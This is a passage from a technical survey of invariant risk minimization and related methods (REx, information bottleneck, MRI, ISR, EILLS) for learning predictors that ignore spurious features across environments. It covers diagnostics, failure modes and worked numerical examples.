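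If this explanation is right, IRM's lead should disappear for models that can't memorise. IRM had no lead in the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, which used a linear layer with only 768 inputs for tens of thousands of texts.

The environments may also not have been quite identical. Zhou and colleagues estimate diversity from how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and the estimate at γ = 0 was 0.12. With two environments of 1,000 images each, chance alone would typically produce about 0.03. Differences in tuning could also account for the seven-point lead over ERM. Such a lead does not show that IRM has found an invariance, so an experiment should include identical environments as a control.

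### When the environments suffice but the search is too hard

Even with diverse environments and plenty of data, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction, which an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples. They prove that no efficient algorithm can find it if recovering a certain kind of hidden sparse pattern is as hard as they assume. The construction needs only two environments. The hardness assumption resembles well-known conjectures, such as the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but it does not follow from them.

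*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) relies on a more standard assumption, P ≠ NP. It proves that deciding whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard even with only two environments, so under that assumption no efficient algorithm can do it in general. The problem stays hard even when the answer is identifiable from the data.

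Both results concern the worst case and give little information about typical data. In the synthetic experiments, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, but those data sets were designed to contain many nearly invariant features. In practice, the results are useful for diagnosing why IRM fails. If it fails even though the environments are diverse, and a more thorough search does better on the same data, then the difficulty lies in the search.

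### A check to run before training

The theory suggests a check that takes far less work than training and testing a series of IRM models:

1. List the features that might be spurious, such as background, camera, site, date or annotator. Measure each one, if necessary by labelling a sample by hand.
2. Compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, and take the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest.
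3. Put the correlations in a table with one row per feature and one column per environment, and subtract the first column from the others. If the rows of differences are linearly dependent, or nearly so, some combination of features hardly varies.
4. Decide whether to train, collect more examples, or look for different environments.

Zhou and colleagues propose steps similar to the second and fourth. When nobody has measured the features, they train an ordinary ERM model, compute the ranges on the features it has learned, and take the median. A median can't reveal a single unvaried correlate among a hundred features, so the range of each suspect feature is more useful. The features should come from an ERM model because IRM training lowers the ranges. On Colored MNIST, the median fell from 0.040 to 0.011 as IRM suppressed colour.

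A range also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 1,000 examples in each of two environments, the difference between two weak correlations has a standard error of about 0.045, so a range below about 0.09 may be due to chance. Chance produces larger ranges when there are more environments.

Even a clear range can mislead if the environments also change the causes of the label. In case 2, the correlation of X₂ with Y is 0.82 in one environment and 0.91 in the other, a range of 0.10. The range for X₁, the stable cause, is even larger, at 0.19. Both correlations change because the variance of X₁ differs between the environments, but the way X₂ arises from Y stays the same, so IRM keeps X₂.

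If a trusted feature can be measured, a better test is to fit the label on the trusted and suspected features together, separately in each environment, and compare the suspected feature's weights. In case 2, the weight on X₂ is ½ in both environments, which shows that they don't expose X₂ as spurious. In the original three-variable example, the weights differ between environments, so IRM has a difference it can use.

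The decision in step 4 depends on which shortage the measurements show:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| A suspect's range is no larger than chance | Look for environments in which it differs; more examples from the same ones will not help |
| Each suspect varies, but some combination does not | Add an environment that changes the suspects separately |
| All directions vary, but only slightly | Collect more examples, in proportion to 1/γ², or find environments that differ more |
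| All directions vary clearly | Train, and if IRM fails, examine the penalty, λ and the search |

No universal threshold separates these cases. The formula for n* contains a constant that nobody knows for a real data set, so you can use it to compare two plans for collecting data but not to tell whether either is sufficient. A later section covers how to find or create the missing variation.

### What the check cannot see

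*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes a circularity that affects the list in step 1. Identifying spurious correlations requires suitable environments, but defining those environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Someone who knows how people collected the data can list suspected spurious features without first having suitable environments. The list will still omit features that nobody suspects, such as a watermark or one annotator's habit, although these may turn up among the features of an ERM model.

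A more basic problem is that a range near zero can come from either a true cause of the label or a spurious feature whose correlation with the label doesn't vary across the environments. In case 1, the digit's correlation with the label is 0.5 in both environments and the colour's is 0.8 in both, so both ranges are zero. A screening rule that prefers features with a strong and stable correlation would choose colour. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) makes the same point with cows and camels, where the background looks stable in the selected training data but is not stable in general.

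Formal conditions do not remove the ambiguity. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that the data identify the right set of predictors under conditions much like Patel's, including that adding a spurious predictor makes the relation vary. Verifying that condition requires already knowing which predictors are spurious. A clear range shows that a feature's relation to the label can change. A feature with a range near zero belongs on a separate list of unresolved features, with a note of what would have to change in the world to break its relation to the label.

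## Failures that remain when the environments do vary

IRM can still return a bad predictor when the environments expose every spurious feature. The remedy depends on the cause, so it is worth knowing what an unvaried correlate looks like in training. The two worked cases show the pattern:

- The IRMv1 penalty is near zero on the training data, and also on fresh examples from the same environments.
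- Among examples with the same score, the average label is the same in every training environment.
- A model trained without one of the environments also works in that one.
- Changing λ makes no difference, because ERM and IRM choose the same rule.

Most of the failures below break this pattern somewhere.

### What a single scaling factor misses

IRMv1 checks whether multiplying all of a predictor's outputs by the same number would lower its risk in some environment. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel in this check. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates this with the two-bit model of digit and colour. The digit predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table compares ERM, exact IRM and the relaxed problem that IRMv1 approaches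 as λ grows, all with unlimited data.

| | ERM | Exact IRM | Relaxed IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of prediction when the bits agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Size of prediction when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at 20% colour error | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at 25% colour error | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at 90% colour error (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Relaxed IRM does worse than ERM in the test environment, although it was designed to protect against exactly this kind of change. The published test loss for ERM seems slightly too low, since the ERM rule in the table gives a loss of 0.30, but ERM still does better at that value.

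To see why, write a rule as aX₁ + bX₂, where X₁ is the digit and X₂ the colour. Let A be 1 minus twice the digit's error rate, which is 0.8 here, and let B be the same quantity for colour. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then

(a² + b² − aA) + bB(2aA − 1).

The gradient in the penalty of IRMv1, the relaxed version of IRM, can be zero for two different values of B only if the term multiplied by B and the remaining terms are both zero. One way is to set the weight on colour, b, to zero, which leaves the digit rule and the rule that always predicts zero. The other is to set the weight on the digit, a, to 1/(2A), which requires b² = ½ − 1/(4A²). With A = 0.8, this gives a = 0.625 and b = ±0.33. ERM's weight on colour is only 0.25, so IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does.

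In the first training environment, the average label has size 0.95 when the bits agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The relaxed rule predicts 0.96 and 0.29, so its predictions are slightly too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree. Scaling the predictions up slightly would help the second case as much as it hurt the first, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale is zero. In the test environment, the correct values are 0 and 0.98. The rule is badly wrong in both cases, but the derivative is still zero.

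Adding environments does not necessarily help, because the derivative is linear in B. If it is zero at two colour error rates, it is zero at all of them, so environments beyond the first two eliminate no more candidates. IRM then picks the candidate with the lowest training loss, which is the rule with b = 0.33 when the average colour error is below about 0.29. Extra environments change this choice only if they raise the average above that threshold. Above about 0.71, IRM picks the rule with b = −0.33.

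The formula for b² also explains why Colored MNIST, the standard benchmark, did not reveal the problem. The extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time, and in Colored MNIST it does so 25% of the time. The paper finds a similar failure with the logistic loss when the digit predicts the wrong label 5% of the time.

The practical damage is smaller than the losses suggest. All the rules in the table take their sign from the digit, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment, and only their confidence is wrong. When the team trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. It fell behind more clearly when the network processed digit and colour separately.

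Two signs distinguish this failure from one caused by a spurious correlation that stays the same across training environments. Reliance on the spurious feature grows with λ, and examples with the same score have different average labels in different training environments. For example, when the bits disagree, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. Exact IRM compares these averages and finds the digit rule from the same two environments, so the failure is due to the relaxation rather than the faithfulness assumption.

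### When the better of two stable rules is the wrong one

Exact IRM can also choose a poor predictor. The same paper constructs a problem with two features, X₁ and X₂, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. An interaction between the features changes with the environment, so no invariant rule can use both. X₁ is zero with probability ⅓ in every environment, while X₂ is zero with probability ⅓ + 2θ, where θ varies across environments between −1/6 and 1/3.

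The rule based on X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the rule based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the X₂ rule is better in each of them and IRM chooses it. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ becomes almost always zero and carries almost no information. The X₂ rule's loss then approaches 0.50, the loss of a rule that always predicts zero.

The faithfulness assumption holds in this example because the relation between X₂ and the label never changes. However, X₂ is useful more often in some environments than in others. For example, an antibody may indicate a disease equally well in every hospital but be rare in some of them. The checks listed at the start of this section would not catch this problem. A better sign is that the loss varies across training environments with the share of cases in which the feature is absent.

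We could avoid the mistake by requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment, which would select X₁. But no predictor can meet that requirement if label frequencies differ between environments, so it would rule out many good predictors in other problems. The kind of invariance to require therefore depends on what we know about the target environments.

### Invariant near the training data, ordinary elsewhere

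For linear data, enough environments rule out every predictor that uses spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in their Theorem 6.1 that this reasoning breaks down for nonlinear data. They keep their Gaussian model, with s spurious features and E training environments, but let the inputs be any function of the features that does not lose information. In the simplified version of the theorem, every spurious feature has variance 1. They then construct a predictor that looks invariant without being so:

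1. Take the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training environment, and draw a ball of radius √(εs) around it, with ε greater than 1.
2. If an input's spurious features lie inside any of the balls, keep only the invariant features and predict from those.
3. If they lie outside all the balls, keep every feature and predict as ERM would.

The construction relies on a property of high-dimensional noise. The squared distance of an example from its mean is the sum of s squared noise terms, so it is nearly always close to s. Almost every training example therefore lies inside a ball. The share outside is at most

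p = exp(−s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, the fraction p of examples that fall outside the balls is about four in a million. The predictor matches the best invariant one inside the balls and uses the ERM rule, which has a lower training risk, outside them. Its penalty is on the order of p², about 10⁻¹¹, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that even telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many examples.

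In a new environment, the balls can miss almost all of the examples. In this example their radius is about 14. If there are three training environments and the new means are 20 units from every centre, fewer than one new example in ten million lies inside a ball. The predictor then matches ERM on nearly all new examples. Suppose also that the spurious features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough to outweigh the invariant ones, and that ERM's weights on the spurious features suited every training environment reasonably well. By the theorem, the error rate is then above 97.5%, minus a small allowance for examples that still land inside a ball.

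This existence proof shows that the penalised objective does not exclude such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. A network seems unlikely to learn a set of neat spheres, though one that memorises its training data could behave similarly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows a representation to memorise them.

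Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that IRM would generalise if the training environments roughly covered the space of possible environments, but they argue that ERM would then do about as well. Toyota and Fukumizu partly answer this with a proof for exact IRM that assumes faithfulness, so it does not need training data that cover the range of the spurious inputs. The ball predictor doesn't contradict this proof, because its penalty is tiny but not zero, and an exact test with unlimited data would reject it.

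Training on all the environments but one and testing on the one held out can reveal this failure. A predictor that fails this way does well on new examples from the training environments and badly on the held-out one. A predictor that relies on an unvaried correlate does well on both, because the correlate has the same relation to the label in the held-out environment. The test works only if the held-out environment is about as unusual as those where the predictor will later be used.

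### When the invariant features settle the label

In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified a failure that depends on where the labels come from. They call invariant features fully informative if, once we know them, nothing else in the input helps to predict the label, and partially informative otherwise.

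Colored MNIST is partially informative because the colour depends on the label after the random flips, so it carries information about the label that the digit lacks. Photographs that people label by looking at the animal are usually fully informative, because the background does not affect the label. The team thinks that most data sets with human labels are fully informative, except in cases such as a blurred animal that the labeller has to guess from its surroundings.

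In their smallest example, the label equals the invariant feature, which is 0 or 1. The spurious feature copies the invariant one with probability pₑ. If pₑ is 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in another, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. These environments are diverse by the check in the previous section. But the invariant feature determines the label, so the label's distribution given both features is the same in both environments. A representation that keeps both features therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, however many environments we add.

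Many classifiers then have zero training error. Suppose we give the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0.9, and predict 1 when the total is at least 0.95. This classifier is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But if the spurious feature is something like colour intensity, it may later take the value 2. When the invariant feature is 0, the total is then 1.8 and the prediction is wrong.

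The important condition is therefore whether the spurious features stay within the values they took in training, which the paper calls support overlap. It proves the following for linear classification, provided that the training data leave a gap around the true boundary between the classes:

- If both the invariant and the spurious features stay within their training values, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with some weight on spurious features.
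- If only the invariant features do, ERM and IRM both fail.
- If the invariant features may leave their training values, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries fit the training data equally well.

Linear regression does not have this problem. Any weight on the spurious feature would add to the squared error, so the data determine the weights exactly, whereas a range of weights can give zero classification error.

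This distinction had a large effect in the experiments. On the original Colored MNIST, IRM again beat ERM by about 50 points. On a version in which the digit was fully informative, ERM scored 60.3% and IRM 61.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In the numerical version of cows and camels, ERM misclassified 42% of test examples with three training environments, and IRM misclassified 45%. With six environments, IRM's error was 46%. Combining either method with a penalty that compresses the representation reduced the error to zero with three environments. The next section explains how this penalty works.

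The results on photographs are less clear. On camera-trap images, IRM scored 54.6% and ERM 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ERM. On a data set of everyday objects, IRM did worse than ERM on average, and its results varied widely. The team assumed without testing that the labels in both sets were fully informative.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that a classifier can put weight on a shortcut without making errors. In Li's model, the invariant feature and the shortcut each take two values. When the invariant feature determines the label, regularised ERM gives the shortcut a positive weight, smaller than the invariant feature's, and the resulting classifier makes no mistakes in any environment.

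When the invariant feature is noisy, ERM relies on the shortcut whenever the shortcut is more accurate in training. Suppose the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, so ERM uses the shortcut. In a new environment where the shortcut is right 35% of the time, the error rises to 65%. But where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, ERM still does better than the invariant rule would. Showing that a model uses a shortcut is therefore not enough to show that it will fail.

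Toyota and Fukumizu's result for classification does not cover noiseless labels, because their proof requires at least two labels to be possible for every value of the invariant features.

The previous section's test, which fits the label on trusted and suspected features together, also detects this failure. When the trusted features are fully informative, the suspected feature's weight is close to zero in every environment, although its own correlation with the label varies widely. An unvaried correlate instead has the same nonzero weight in every environment, such as the ½ in case 2. In the present failure, the suspected feature can be dropped with no loss of training accuracy, but dropping an unvaried correlate lowers that accuracy, so somebody has to decide whether to trust it.

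### What sampling noise does to exact invariance

The results so far assume unlimited data. Lopez-Paz describes IRM as "doubly underspecified" in practice, because training includes only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each.

In the two-bit model, IRM finds the digit rule when the digit is wrong 25% of the time in all three environments and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* then changes the digit's error rates slightly, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, to imitate a finite sample. The best weight on the digit is now 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. No single weight is optimal in all three, and the only predictor that passes even the relaxed test is the one that always predicts zero. Deviations of half a percentage point are typical of samples with about 7,500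 examples per environment, so the problem is not limited to tiny data sets.

IRMv1 copes better because it tolerates small violations. At moderate λ, its solutions are nearly the same for the exact and the altered rates, but a large enough λ abruptly produces the zero predictor. A rough calculation puts the switch at a λ of around 10,000 for these rates. The penalty that sampling noise adds is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so with ten times the data, λ could be about ten times as large before the switch. A model has this problem if its predictions collapse to a constant as λ rises, and if the collapse happens at a larger λ when there are more data. Raising λ or adding data does not change a model's reliance on an unvaried correlate.

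The paper suggests requiring only approximate invariance, accepting a classifier if its risk in each environment is within some ε of the best possible for that representation. In this example, the digit rule with a weight of ½ is within 0.00005 of the best in every environment, while the best compromise for colour alone falls short by about 0.019. Any tolerance between those two figures accepts the digit rule and rejects colour alone. The paper calls the practical implementation an open challenge. A tolerance large enough for sampling noise would also accept predictors like Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, which violates invariance by much less than that tolerance.

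Sample size also matters on real text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a case study by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM's advantage over ERM depended on the number of examples, how many of them contained the spurious cue, and how strongly the cue predicted the label. The advantage was small on naturally occurring data.

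### Networks that fit every training label

A large network can make the IRMv1 penalty vanish without learning anything invariant, because a low enough training risk guarantees a small penalty whichever features the network uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in the penalty is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L limits how quickly the derivative changes as we rescale the predictions. The bound holds because a risk cannot be negative. If a risk that was almost zero had a steep slope, a small step downhill would take it below zero.

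Suppose a network gives every training example a logit of 15 in favour of the correct label. The penalty in each environment is then about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so even with λ at 100,000 it adds only 0.000002 to the objective.

This can be true even though Qiao and Low found that the IRMv1 penalty hinders memorisation, because the result depends on when the penalty takes effect. If every example has the same logit m in favour of its label, the derivative has size m/(1 + eᵐ). This is zero at m = 0, rises to a peak at m ≈ 1.28 and then falls towards zero. A large λ from the start can keep the network below the peak, where the penalty pushes confidence down. A network that memorised its data during a warm-up period is already past the peak, where the penalty pushes confidence up.

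Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that methods other than IRMv1 share the difficulty. They study a linear model with two environments and many more dimensions than examples. A core feature predicts the label equally well in both environments, while the strength of a spurious feature differs between them. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core one and their other conditions hold, any method that separates all the training examples with some margin has, with 99% probability, a worst-case error of at least 50%. An invariant classifier that separates the data does exist, but no method can reliably pick it out from the others that do.

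The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions, the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular. To get an example right with a margin, the classifier has to include some of that example's input vector. Each example from the environment with the strong spurious feature contributes a little of the spurious direction, and these contributions add up. Examples from the other environment can cancel them only if the spurious feature is clearly reversed there and there are enough such examples.

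In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 beat ERM in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, both fitted the training data perfectly and IRMv1's worst-case accuracy became nearly the same as ERM's. Four other methods for learning invariant or robust predictors also ended up performing about the same as ERM.

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by imposing invariance on data that the model has not yet fitted. They split each environment's examples in half and train one classifier per environment on the first halves, allowing it to memorise them. They then use the second halves to choose how to mix the two classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. This step fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise the data. They prove that their method finds a nearly invariant classifier under the same data model in which every method that fits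 all the labels fails. It still needs environments that differ in the strength of the spurious feature.

A simple diagnostic based on the same idea is to compute the penalty on held-out examples from the training environments. If the penalty is tiny on the training examples and much larger on the held-out ones, the network has memorised its data. If the network instead relies on a correlate that does not vary across those environments, the penalty is near zero on both.

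Training only part of a model may also help. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer in their text experiments, so that differences in capacity could not explain IRMv1's advantage over ERM. But they did not train the full language model for comparison, so the experiments do not show how much of that advantage would remain in a network that can fit every label.

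## Other objectives that use the same environments

Many of IRM's failures come from the way it tests for invariance. Researchers have proposed several other tests that use the same data but compare a different quantity across environments. Each fixes a particular fault in IRM but requires an assumption about how the environments differ.

### Equal errors: risk extrapolation

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but their relation to the label does not. Keeping the whole input then satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM gives the same rule as ERM. That rule can still do badly in other environments if the model is too simple to fit every kind of input, because ERM gives more weight to common inputs.

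Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, designed a method for covariate shift and spurious features together. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in risk between environments:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(f) + β · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)),

where m is the number of training environments. At β = 0 this is ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal, if necessary by making predictions worse in the easier environments.

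The name REx comes from an earlier form of the objective. Worst-case training minimises the largest weighted average of the training risks, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. This form of REx also allows negative weights, down to some limit. With two environments and a limit of −1, the objective is twice the larger risk minus the smaller one, which equals the larger risk plus the gap between them. The negative weights extrapolate to environments that differ in the same direction as the training ones, but by more.

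Suppose a model must guess whether a job is cheap or costly with no useful information. Mistaking a costly job for a cheap one incurs a loss of 4, and the opposite mistake incurs a loss of 1. If costly jobs make up 10% of one training environment and 15% of the other, ERM always guesses "cheap". Its average loss is 0.5 in training but 4 in an environment where every job is costly. REx guesses "costly" 80% of the time and has an average loss of 0.8 in every environment.

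On Colored MNIST, REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for worst-case training, all with settings tuned on the test data. In other experiments, the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. Under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance in a random search over 340 settings, and REx did so in only 2% to 24% of the trials.

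Equal error is a different requirement from a stable relation. Take the variables of case 2, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let s² be the variance of X₁, v that of the noise in Y and u that of the noise in X₂. The rule aX₁ + bX₂ has the mean squared error

(1 − a − b)²s² + (1 − b)²v + b²u.

Suppose all three variances are 1 in one environment and a single one of them is larger in the other. With a very large β, the variance that changes determines which rule REx selects:

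| What changes | Exact IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X₁ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
| Noise in Y | X₁ | X₂ |
| Noise in X₂ | X₁ | X₁ |

When the noise in Y changes, REx produces a rule that uses the effect and drops the cause. The error is independent of v only if b = 1, and the best a is then zero. This rule has an error of 1 in both environments, whereas the error of the causal rule rises with v. If X₂ later shifts by 10, the error of the REx rule rises to 101.

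In the original three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of X₁ and the noise in Y change together, and REx again selects X₂. This agrees with experiments by Krueger and colleagues, in which REx did poorly on the synthetic regressions whose label noise differed between environments. They explain that REx can't distinguish irreducible noise from a poor fit.

The main theorem for REx covers linear models in which the equation for Y is the same in every environment and the noise in Y is equally large for all inputs. REx then recovers the true causal weights if, for every input, the training environments include three interventions that set it to different values. If the weight on an input were wrong, the error would be a quadratic function of the value we set. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the error couldn't be the same under all three interventions.

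The theorem requires interventions on every input, which rules out correlates that don't vary across environments. Without those interventions, REx keeps the correlate. In case 2, the rule (X₁ + X₂)/2 has an error of 0.5 in both environments, so REx doesn't penalize it. In case 1, the environments are identical, so every rule has the same risk in each and REx is equivalent to ERM.

### Less information: IRM with a bottleneck

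When the invariant features fully determine the label, IRM's constraint allows a classifier to also use spurious features, however much they vary. Ahuja and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. This follows the information bottleneck principle of keeping what helps predict the label and compressing the rest.

Entropy measures how much information a variable carries. In the two-bit example from the previous section, the invariant feature alone has 1 bit of entropy. If the spurious feature copies it 90% of the time, the pair has about 1.47 bits. Both representations allow perfect prediction in training, so the bottleneck selects the one with lower entropy, which is the invariant feature alone.

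Entropy is hard to minimise in a neural network. The practical objective uses the variance of the output instead, because a given variance sets an upper limit on the entropy:

minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty) + γ · Var(Φ) ].

Setting λ to zero gives ERM with a bottleneck. In the two-bit example, ordinary gradient descent also removes the spurious weight eventually, but very slowly. For one choice of settings, Ahuja and colleagues prove that by the time the bottleneck has brought the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight below 0.001, the ratio under plain ERM is still at least 0.09.

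Compression can also favour the wrong feature. Suppose the label indicates whether two invariant bits differ, but 25% of labels are flipped at random. A spurious bit then copies the final label with an error rate near 10%. This bit predicts the label more accurately than the invariant pair and carries half as much information. Only the invariance penalty discourages using it, and only if the bit's error rate varies between environments.

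The main theorem shows that the bottleneck succeeds with or without the IRM constraint in linear classification when the invariant features are fully informative and stay within their training range. ERM and IRM fail in this setting without the bottleneck. In linear regression where the spurious features carry extra information about the label, IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck if there are more than 2d suitably varied environments, where d is the number of inputs. ERM fails in this second setting even with the bottleneck.

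The classification half of the theorem does not require the spurious features to vary between environments, so the bottleneck can remove one that doesn't vary, provided it is redundant. The bottleneck doesn't help in case 1, where colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks. Colour alone gives the full 90% training accuracy, so the entropy-based version would keep colour and discard the digit. With squared error and λ = 0, the variance-based version divides every prediction by 1 + γ, which leaves the model just as dependent on colour.

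The experiments broadly fit the theory. On the version of Colored MNIST with a fully informative digit, the bottleneck raised accuracy from about 61% to 72%. On the original version, ERM with a bottleneck reached only 50%, compared with 67% for IRM and 68% for IRM with a bottleneck.

Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining both penalties when nobody knows which situation applies, but their own results show that this is not always a safe default. On the numerical version of cows and camels with six environments, the combined method misclassified 43% of test examples, while ERM with a bottleneck misclassified 2%. The two penalties need balancing, and the theorem doesn't specify how.

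### The average prediction for each label

IRMv1 sometimes accepts predictors that use spurious features, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace this to the condition IRMv1 tests. With squared error, the condition is E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment, where f is the prediction. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so meeting the condition in every environment doesn't make either side equal across environments.

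Their alternative, MRI (short for "mirror-reflected IRM"), swaps the roles of prediction and label. IRM holds constant the average label for each prediction, and MRI holds constant the average prediction for each label. The practical version, MRI-v1, minimises the average training risk subject to

E[f(Xᵉ)Yᵉ] being the same in every training environment.

For a linear predictor, these are linear equations in the weights, so MRI-v1 has a single optimum and, unlike IRMv1, gives the same result wherever training starts.

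MRI-v1 helps on the two-bit problem in which relaxed IRM did worse than ERM. For the rule aX₁ + bX₂, where X₁ is the digit and X₂ the colour, the quantity that MRI-v1 holds constant is 0.8a + 0.6b in one training environment and 0.8a + 0.5b in the other. These are equal only if b is zero, so MRI-v1 finds the digit rule, with a test loss of 0.18 instead of 0.38.

Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious features and the features' average products with the label vary in enough directions. The proof uses the differences in those products between environments. If a spurious feature's average product with the label is the same in every environment, these differences are all zero, so the constraint doesn't limit the feature's weight, and MRI-v1 uses the feature whenever it lowers the training risk.

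Unlike IRM, MRI also requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in all environments, a limitation stated in the paper. Case 2 breaks this requirement because the variance of X₁ changes. The constraint then forces a + b = 0, and MRI-v1 selects (X₂ − X₁)/2. This rule has errors of 1.5 and 4.5 in training and 26.5 after the shift, which is worse than either IRM or ERM. Hospitals that differ in how sick their patients are would break the requirement in the same way.

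Whether MRI-v1 beats IRMv1 in practice depends on the optimiser and the measure. With a simple penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to predicting zero, while MRI-v1 never did. With a better method of enforcing the constraint, IRMv1 reached 91% test accuracy and MRI-v1 90% on a Colored MNIST variant with 10% label noise. IRMv1 still had a higher test loss (0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI-v1) because its confidence was wrong more often than its classifications were. On two real-photograph datasets, neither method improved much on ERM.

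### Finding the directions that do not move

If the goal is to find features that stay put, one can look for them directly. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, do this for the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the label generates both the invariant and the spurious features. Their method, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

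1. Average the inputs with positive labels, separately in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments.
3. Project the data onto the remaining directions and train an ordinary classifier there.

The method avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem, because the second step is a standard matrix calculation and the third has a single optimum. It needs as many environments as IRM does, one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

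The ISR-Cov variant compares covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments. In the earlier example of a misleading combination, the two spurious features have means of 1 and 0.5 in one environment and 0 and 2.5 in the other. Twice the first feature plus the second averages 2.5 in both, so ISR-Mean keeps this combination. But each feature's variance rises from 1 to 2 between the environments, so ISR-Cov removes both features and every combination of them.

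ISR-Cov needs so few environments because the model assumes that all the spurious features in an environment have the same variance. A single change in variance therefore exposes all of them at once. If a new camera made one spurious feature noisier but didn't affect another, ISR-Cov would keep the unaffected one.

A correlate that doesn't vary across environments has the same class average and covariance in all of them, so both versions treat it as invariant. If the environments are identical, no direction can be distinguished from the others. The user still has to specify how many directions to keep, so with finite data, sampling noise would determine which ones.

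Wang and colleagues applied the method to features that trained networks extracted from real data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for networks trained with ERM.

| Data set | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |

These gains are large, but each environment in these tests corresponded to one value of the spurious feature, such as a water background or a land background. Somebody had already identified and labelled the feature, so the results provide little evidence about finding one that nobody suspects. For networks already trained to do well on their worst group, the gain was less than one percentage point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

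*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extended the approach to regression and to more than two classes. Extra classes reduce the number of environments required, because each class supplies its own set of averages. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, 11 environments are enough in the paper's model, compared with 101 for two classes.

### Statistical estimators and their limits

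Statisticians have meanwhile returned to ICP's setting, in which the inputs are meaningful variables. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, wanted a method that uses invariance to estimate the causal weights without ICP's habit of returning nothing. Their estimator, EILLS, minimises

Σₑ E[(Y − β·X)²] + γ Σⱼ Σₑ (E[(Y − β·X)Xⱼ])²,

where j runs only over the inputs with nonzero weight. The penalty is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated, in every environment, with every input that the rule uses. IRMv1 runs one check per environment on the prediction as a whole, and EILLS runs a separate check on each input, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

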